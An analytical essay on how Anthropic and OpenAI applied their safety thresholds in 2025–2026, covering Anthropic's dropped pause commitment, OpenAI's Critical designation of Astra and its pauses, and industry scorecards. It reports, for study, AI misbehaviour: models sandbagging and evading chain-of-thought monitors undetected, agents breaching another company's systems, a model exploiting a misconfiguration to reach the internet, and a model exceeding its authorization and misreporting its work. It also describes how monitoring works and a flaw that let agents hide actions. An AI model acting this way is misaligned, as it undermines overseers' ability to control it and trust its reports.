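Anthropic's elicitation has a similar history. In October 2024, the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Models were much further from the thresholds then, so fear of a pause probably doesn't explain the omissions. The problem remained in February 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the next model's system card, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had under-elicited the model on one test badly enough to undermine its confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. He would have assumed that future models had the ability being tested.

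Anthropic's handling of AI R&D-4 is more encouraging. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, when it ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required much the same work, so Anthropic in effect took the precaution without declaring the threshold crossed. This was feasible because the precaution was a report, whereas CBRN-4 called for safeguards that nobody knew how to build. For CBRN-4, the company relied entirely on its judgement that the model fell short.

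### The grey zone

Anthropic could once clear a model with simple tests, but its later models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, which put them in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

Laboratory trials give better evidence but take a long time, and the randomised one that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results. If researchers had started a nine-month trial with Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic would have released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before it ended. A finding that Opus 4 had passed a threshold would still have been useful, because later models are usually more capable, but a finding that it had not would not have ruled out that the newer models had.

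Designating Opus 4 as a precaution had caused Anthropic little disruption because the safeguards were ready. The same response at CBRN-4 could have meant a halt lasting years. A developer that sincerely applies the precautionary rule when it causes little disruption can still find reasons to avoid it when following it would be ruinous. The record doesn't prove that this happened, since CBRN-4 was a much higher bar and the models may well have been below it.

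The grey zone also undermined the plan for persuading governments. In 2023, METR's proposal for these policies assumed that a company forced to continue by reckless rivals would announce that AI posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that companies would cross a single line, late enough to convince the public but early enough to prevent serious danger. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone, and he thinks people would mostly see a pause during that time as crying wolf.

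### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped those words. Anthropic could have kept the pause and defined the ASL-4 safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

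The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risks low.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
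| Helping expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; give policymakers advice on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems won't do it |
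| Automating the work of top research teams | Complete projects on security, record-keeping, alignment and attacks on its own safeguards; publish the findings with outside review | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

A finding in the second row could previously have led to a halt until Anthropic could keep out state attackers. Such a finding now commits the company to using its existing protections more widely. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in operation, as Williams and Freund point out, but the stronger safeguards became recommendations.

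Anthropic will still delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model in the bottom row and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then hold back development and release until it can make the industry-wide argument or loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse. In both cases, Anthropic has to judge its rivals as well as its model, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to do so.

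The thresholds for AI research changed more than any others. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, along with the obligation to write a case at that level. It kept a single, much higher threshold for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5.

The company then revised the definition twice in five months. In April, it clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold. To double the rate of progress, effective scale would have to grow 81-fold in a year, which is two normal years of growth.

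Since July, the threshold has also covered any model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research and other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same. It argued that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace could be a reason to expect no acceleration. This reasoning is coherent, but it means a model could do a very large share of the company's research without reaching the threshold.

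### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Anthropic replaced the threatened pause with two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic estimates the danger from all its released models and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also has to set out the evidence and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest when they only have to describe the risk, whatever it is.

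The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic believes the industry's overall risk is high but wants to continue partly because its own models add little to that risk, the company must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These rules make the argument from competition more visible than the old escape clause did, though the people who approve it still belong to Anthropic's own governing bodies.

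Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees an almost complete version and has 30 days to publish comments. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they shouldn't get all their income from companies like Anthropic. Karnofsky says these conditions are hard to meet, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to those organisations.

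The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to take over as the forcing function. Its goals also include central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and proposals for regulation that grows stricter as risks rise. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them. A missed goal would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders, and Karnofsky expects performance reviews to reflect that. He admits this is a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but hopes more realistic goals will make up for it.

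The worked example gives some reason to doubt that, since a developer tested thoroughly but built no safeguards when a halt would hurt it very little. Anthropic has removed most of what it stood to lose by finding danger. Honest assessment should therefore become easier, but whether Anthropic builds the next safeguards now depends much more on fear of embarrassment and on the consciences of its staff.

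The AI research threshold also still creates some of the earlier incentive to avoid finding danger. Declaring that a model has passed it can trigger outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, a delay. A company worried about either would prefer to find that its model falls short, or that a rival is close behind.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

Many people had understood the old commitment as binding, and some lost trust in Anthropic when it changed. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but notes that the policy always allowed revisions and had an escape clause. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year of effort.

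Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but they came to accept it after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed that pausing would make it lose its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which gave it an incentive to play down risk. Williams and Freund preferred a company that openly drops a promise it won't keep.

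That argument assumes the promise had no effect while it lasted. A rule can make staff work harder even if the company would abandon it at the last moment, provided they aren't sure that it would. Some critics suggested that Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause until it had to choose whether to honor it. Karnofsky replies that the old rule was distorting risk assessments and plans every day, and that staff couldn't follow both the Roadmap and the old ASL-4 requirements. He also feared that if Anthropic invoked the clause and nobody was alarmed, other companies would learn that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

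They may learn the same thing from version 3.0. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. Karnofsky doubts that much would be lost. He thinks no frontier company would have paused alone for long because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 test that prediction.

He also disputes that one company pausing alone would prompt governments to act. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company that fell behind would also have less influence, in his view, just as the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw. He can still imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but isn't confident that he could define them in advance.

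Williams and Freund object that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation that binds everyone. Another critic accused Karnofsky of avoiding responsibility for bringing such regulation about. Karnofsky says there is little political interest in rules strong enough to keep the risks low. This reply is incomplete, because the companies' lobbying helps determine what politicians think is possible. Anthropic has at least made proposals for regulation one of its Roadmap goals.

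Someone who had argued in 2023 for slowing AI development directly made a more sweeping criticism. He wrote that "If-then commitments are dead", because nobody had produced tests clear enough to trigger them and the few companies that tried them had come to regret it. He preferred measures such as legal liability and a halt to building data centres. Such a halt would not give developers a reason to avoid finding danger, since it would apply whatever their tests showed. But his verdict is too strong, because Anthropic's commitment took effect in May 2025 without a clear test result, and the safeguards were ready. A defender of the policies replied that politicians had shown even less interest in slowing AI immediately.

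The most serious objection for honest risk assessment is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. Williams and Freund wanted it to promise minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals and to help create organisations that could review its reports. Karnofsky replied that outside review was experimental and risky, because a careless reviewer with access to secrets could do damage that Anthropic would struggle to answer in public. Anthropic was already voluntarily seeking a review of its first Risk Report. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer, which partly meets the objection. In July, Anthropic stopped promising full reports to all staff with normal clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, so fewer insiders may be able to check what the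 public version leaves out.

### A rough before-and-after test

If the threat of a pause had been biasing Anthropic's judgement, the company should have become more willing to declare thresholds reached once it dropped the pause. The judgements it published after February 2026 allow a rough check of this.

On known weapons, Anthropic did become more direct. In May 2025, it said only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of that model's system card, Anthropic judged that it had probably crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had the safeguards for this threshold in place both times, so a positive finding would have had little consequence for the company before the change as well as after it. The newer model was also far more capable.

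The threshold for novel weapons is a better test, because the consequences of crossing it did become lighter. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it. According to a copy of the system card, *claude fable 5*, the company considered this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old policy, that admission would have come close to conceding that the model had reached CBRN-4, which referred to substantially helping state programmes. Anthropic's willingness to publish it is the best sign that the new policy has made its assessments more candid.

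But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under the February wording, a model would cross it if it could significantly help threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the May wording, the model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could get from designing a weapon to using it. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of company documents.

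The new wording is stricter about what the model must be able to do but looser about the damage, since a weapon only has to be as harmful as COVID-19. Under the February wording, it would have been hard to conclude that a model that significantly helps well-resourced groups was below the threshold, unless the weapons fell short of the damage that wording required. Anthropic may have just been improving a vague definition. But it made the change after dropping the pause and just before a close judgment, so the threat of a halt can't be the only thing that makes a company reluctant to declare a threshold reached. Bad publicity and regulators' attention are other possible reasons.

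We can learn least from the AI research threshold, because Anthropic raised it so far. In February, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. In July, it found that the more capable Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The higher threshold is enough to explain why Anthropic could more easily conclude that the stronger model fell short.

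Rising capability would make the comparison hard to interpret even if the definitions hadn't changed. More capable models should cross more thresholds, so an increase in positive findings wouldn't show that Anthropic had become more honest. They also score near the maximum on more tests, which makes it harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's admissions of this uncertainty might look like new candour. The staff who judged Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may also have known that colleagues were trying to drop the pause. If so, they already had less reason to expect that a positive finding would trigger one.

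The other half of the prediction, that lighter consequences would slow work on safeguards, is also untested. Anthropic met its Roadmap goal of launching security research projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Whether it meets the new goals will be better evidence on this question than the launch was.

A fairer test would hold both the model and the threshold fixed. Anthropic and outsiders could each judge, from the same evidence, whether Opus 5 meets the old definition of AI R&D-4. Anthropic would now lose little by saying yes. If it did, and the outsiders thought the evidence for Opus 4.6 had been nearly as strong, that would suggest the old rule had influenced the February judgement.

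## OpenAI's threshold decisions and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI kept its pause rule after Anthropic dropped its own, and in 2026 it had to apply that rule to models' cyberattack capabilities. Cyber tests are easier to interpret than tests for biological weapons, because an attack program either works or doesn't. In February, OpenAI treated a coding model as High, the lower of its framework's two levels, and in September it designated another model, Astra, as Critical. It also stopped work several times that year, mostly for reasons other than a model reaching a threshold.

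### GPT-5.3-Codex and a dispute over wording

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to a brief Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The designation was precautionary, like the one it had made for biology in 2025.

Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that is High for cybersecurity. Before using such a model internally on a large scale, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts in ways its developers didn't intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards and so had broken a new California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied breaking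 the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment requirement only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

The framework gives this reply only weak support. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the harm a High model could do, but doesn't make the required safeguards listed beside that description conditional on it. In a separate table, OpenAI suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category. OpenAI therefore classified the model's capability cautiously but interpreted the resulting safeguard requirements in its own favor. A precautionary designation places little burden on a developer if the developer can also decide which safeguards the designation requires.

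### From the first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, which was still in development, played no part in the breach.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

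On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

The company also described a more compute-intensive way to monitor its models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

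OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same post, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, it began releasing the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### What the tests found

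A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text in the process. It also found and used two flaws that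 nobody had previously reported.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which keeps web content away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

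These results are impressive, but they don't obviously meet the threshold's wording, which requires attacks on many systems. OpenAI may have had evidence that it didn't publish. Still, a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued over the word "many", or pointed out that experts led some of the tests. OpenAI resolved those doubts against its own short-term interest, which is evidence that it didn't interpret the threshold generously in this case.

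OpenAI also tested more than it had to. It suspected that the perfect ExploitBench score came from memorised solutions, and it wrote a new test to check. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could have accepted that explanation without testing it.

### The safeguards and their gaps

OpenAI had to protect against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and expanded its monitoring of those users to catch attacks spread over several conversations. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

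That comparison probably overstates the improvement against new attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AI attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes the result more convincing than a test on familiar attacks alone.

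Refusals alone can't stop a persistent attacker. If each of 20 jailbreaks had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, there would be about an 83 percent chance that at least one worked. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers outside the model and on staff who respond to new jailbreaks.

OpenAI tested Astra for harmful actions by adapting the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach. It added "honeypots", tempting targets that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

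Finding zero failures in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI advised interpreting the results alongside evidence that the model can sometimes recognise when it is being evaluated.

A more serious problem is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI thought this ability might be largely limited to tasks that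 require little reasoning, and stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often when nobody told it to.

OpenAI disclosed this weakness prominently on the day of release, so it wasn't hiding it. But its framework suggests that if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should show that they work despite that ability. OpenAI released Astra partly because it trusted the model not to use the ability. The finding also makes future rule-outs less convincing, since a model that can underperform undetected could appear to be below a threshold it has passed.

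### How much credit the rule deserves

The Astra case is the best recent evidence for the supporters' argument. OpenAI searched hard for dangerous capabilities, announced that its model was more dangerous than any it had previously assessed, and accepted delays and extra computing costs. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

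The halt gave staff a direct reason to finish the safeguards. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers couldn't continue their workloads until they met the new requirements, however long that took. Each team that wanted to resume its training run therefore had to help make it secure. The halt was a small-scale forcing function, with a target that staff could reach in weeks. Anthropic had no prospect of finishing the safeguards for its higher thresholds that quickly.

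Sceptics can point out that only 25 days passed between the first warning and the clearance. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided that its own protections were good enough, all while rewriting the framework that governed the decision. On 1 September, it was still running a new wave of attacks on the safeguards it had just declared sufficient. In August, it had promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model's capabilities, but its September post included no results from that testing. Most of the detailed evidence appeared only with the release.

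Speed alone doesn't show that the review was careless, because OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. It had also begun to secure its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, before it had any warning about Astra. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the designation delayed the release, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to honest testing. In the worked example, a developer is more likely to test hard and build safeguards when even light testing has a good chance of finding the danger. Cyber tests are relatively cheap and produce working attacks that are hard to dismiss. Outsiders could also have repeated many of the tests after the release and embarrassed a company that had claimed to find nothing. Developers have much more room to avoid finding danger when they test against biological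 thresholds.

The Hugging Face breach also gave OpenAI a stronger incentive not to miss a danger, because a second incident soon after would have been much harder to excuse. By 10 August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have reported Astra's abilities as openly without the breach.

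A strong result on a cyber test also has commercial value. OpenAI could sell Astra's abilities to people who defend computer systems, and it planned to expand their access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The announcement of a Critical model therefore advertised the model as well as warning about it, whereas the ability to help make biological weapons would hardly be a selling point.

### What the framework required and what stopped

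OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also requires extra protection during development for models the company forecasts will reach that level. This second requirement therefore applied to Astra by 7 August, regardless of what further tests might find.

OpenAI stopped only the parts of Astra's development that did not meet the new controls, and it never announced a complete halt. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that product work, most deployment and most research continued.

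OpenAI could defend this by saying that a model it "cannot rule out" as Critical hasn't yet reached that level, so the full halt didn't apply. Or it could say that the controls it listed on 7 August already amounted to a specification, even though staff were still putting them in place. Both readings are possible, and it is unclear from the August posts which one the company used. The framework would be a stronger rule if outsiders could tell which reading applied.

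The order of events also helped OpenAI. It restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the Critical designation. By then it had also judged Astra safe enough to release. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI therefore never had a model that it formally called Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate, because it dealt with the problem while the model's status was still uncertain.

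The tests and engineering may have taken that long. But another company could use the same sequence to avoid a full halt, by keeping a model in the "cannot rule out" category until its safeguards are ready and then announcing both conclusions together. To prevent this, a framework would need a rule on whether an unresolved suspicion triggers the same halt as a finding.

A partial halt had advantages. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new systems first, so researchers could study the model while other work waited. If it had stopped everything, it would have learned less about Astra's dangers and taken longer to test the safeguards.

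### Incidents stopped more work than thresholds did

Only some of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came from a capability threshold.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during internal use | New evaluations and more alignment work |
| After the July breach | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach | A limited, more secure way to run code, then a review of each workload |
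| Two weeks, reported 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Mainly the breach | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new controls | The possible Critical capability | Work resumed as it met the controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the concern about Astra | Restart under stricter requirements |
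| September, until 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | A security overhaul and no internet access in training |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on safety and alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |

The entry for 20 July comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Pre-deployment evaluations missed the failures, which appeared when employees used the model for real work. No capability threshold would have caught them, because they concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

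OpenAI wasn't entirely consistent about why it paused in August. On 18 August, it presented the breach and the warning about Astra together as reasons to slow down. On 1 September, it described the two-week training pause as a response to the breach. The second account fits the timing better, because the slowdown had begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. Earlier in the week of the first Astra warning, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

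The threshold did lead to safeguards beyond those introduced after the breach. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring when its most capable models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the warning about Astra, it extended monitoring to all of that model's tool use. It also imposed its strictest security on Astra and cyber workloads because of the possible Critical capability. These two later measures are the clearest effects of the threshold, since OpenAI tied them directly to its judgement about the model.

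The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found in its own defences and restarted training on 1 October. The pause therefore led to security work even though no capability threshold had triggered it.

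NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that the pause also covered evaluations. Testing models this capable can itself be dangerous. OpenAI believes that its normal production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but evaluators often remove such safeguards to measure a model's full ability. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to delay its most demanding tests until it can contain them, though it could also use that reason to delay them longer than necessary.

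GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because no outside victim or escaped agent forced OpenAI to act. The company called off the October launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

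OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a developer will act on its own bad test results. But the decision probably cost OpenAI less than withdrawing from the market would have, because customers still had the earlier Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product for businesses.

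The framework may have influenced that decision indirectly. If a model is rated Critical, its alignment is one of the safeguards that can protect against harmful actions, so a failed alignment test can mean a required safeguard is missing. GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that OpenAI had already rated Critical. However, OpenAI didn't give this as its reason, and the published explanation would make sense without any threshold.

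Incidents seem to stop work more readily than thresholds because they leave less to interpret. After a model has broken into another company's systems, staff don't need to estimate whether it could do so, and managers can't avoid the finding by ordering fewer tests. The missing safeguard is usually obvious too. But an incident stops work only after the harm has happened, whereas a capability threshold is meant to make a company act earlier.

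These events are consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would pause alone for long because of a voluntary policy. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for an agreement with its rivals, but its pauses lasted only weeks, and the policy was only one of several causes. A threshold that required safeguards taking a year to build would be a much harder test.

### The unfinished rewrite

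OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without first making the framework update it had expected to make. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said it was responding to more capable models generally, not only to the breach, and intended to involve outside organisations.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revised framework by 18 November, more than two months after it released Astra. Version 2, from April 2025, remained the current public version. It is therefore not yet clear whether the revision will make the duty to halt stronger, weaker or just clearer.

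In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, but OpenAI described it as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that separation could matter because, if regulators enforce only the newer document, a company could break a voluntary promise in the older one without breaking the law.

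OpenAI's practices changed faster than its framework. By November, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal deployments that used tools. During research, when it has the least evidence about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires between stages apply whatever the capability tests show, so the company has less to gain from failing to find danger. But OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is good enough for a model to advance. Version 2 gives the Safety Advisory Group a defined role in reviewing every covered model before deployment, while the November post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. That could be loose wording in a summary, or could mean the group will see fewer decisions.

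Outside checks have already found weaknesses in the monitoring that OpenAI now depends on. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

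## What companies' published evaluations show when compared

Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI alone can't show whether AI developers in general test too little, especially because both publish so much. Since 2025, several outside groups have compared more companies, some grading the companies' frameworks and others their test reports.

### What the scorecards grade

METR made the simplest comparison, by recording which elements appear in twelve companies' policies. All twelve address accountability and how the company will update the policy, and most describe thresholds that the company compares with its test results. The companies have settled on a common outline, but METR counts only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed procedure.

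*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores the details of twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34 percent, Cohere did worst with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

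Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Such loose wording lets a company wait until after a bad result to decide whether to stop.

Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written but didn't check whether the companies kept their commitments. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

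The *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. For risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

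The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute couldn't verify what the companies said about themselves. Only five companies answered its survey. Some indicators, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, have little to do with testing. Anthropic kept the highest overall grade after dropping its pause, so the grades don't measure pause rules. The institute's evidence on how each company tested its models is more useful here than the grades.

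### How hard companies test

The table shows what the institute found in five companies' reports on their flagship models.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a version that rarely refuses | Yes, for weapons and AI research | Yes, for biology and cyber | Not reported; outside testers had the safety filters off | Yes, for weapons and social engineering | Yes |
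| Gave the model tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Allowed repeated attempts or extra computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Longest access for outside testers before release | Not reported | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not reported | No outside testing reported |
| Controlled trial of how much this model helps people | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

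The other four companies reported nothing about elicitation. None of the nine reported training its model on a dangerous task, although someone who stole the weights could train it that way.

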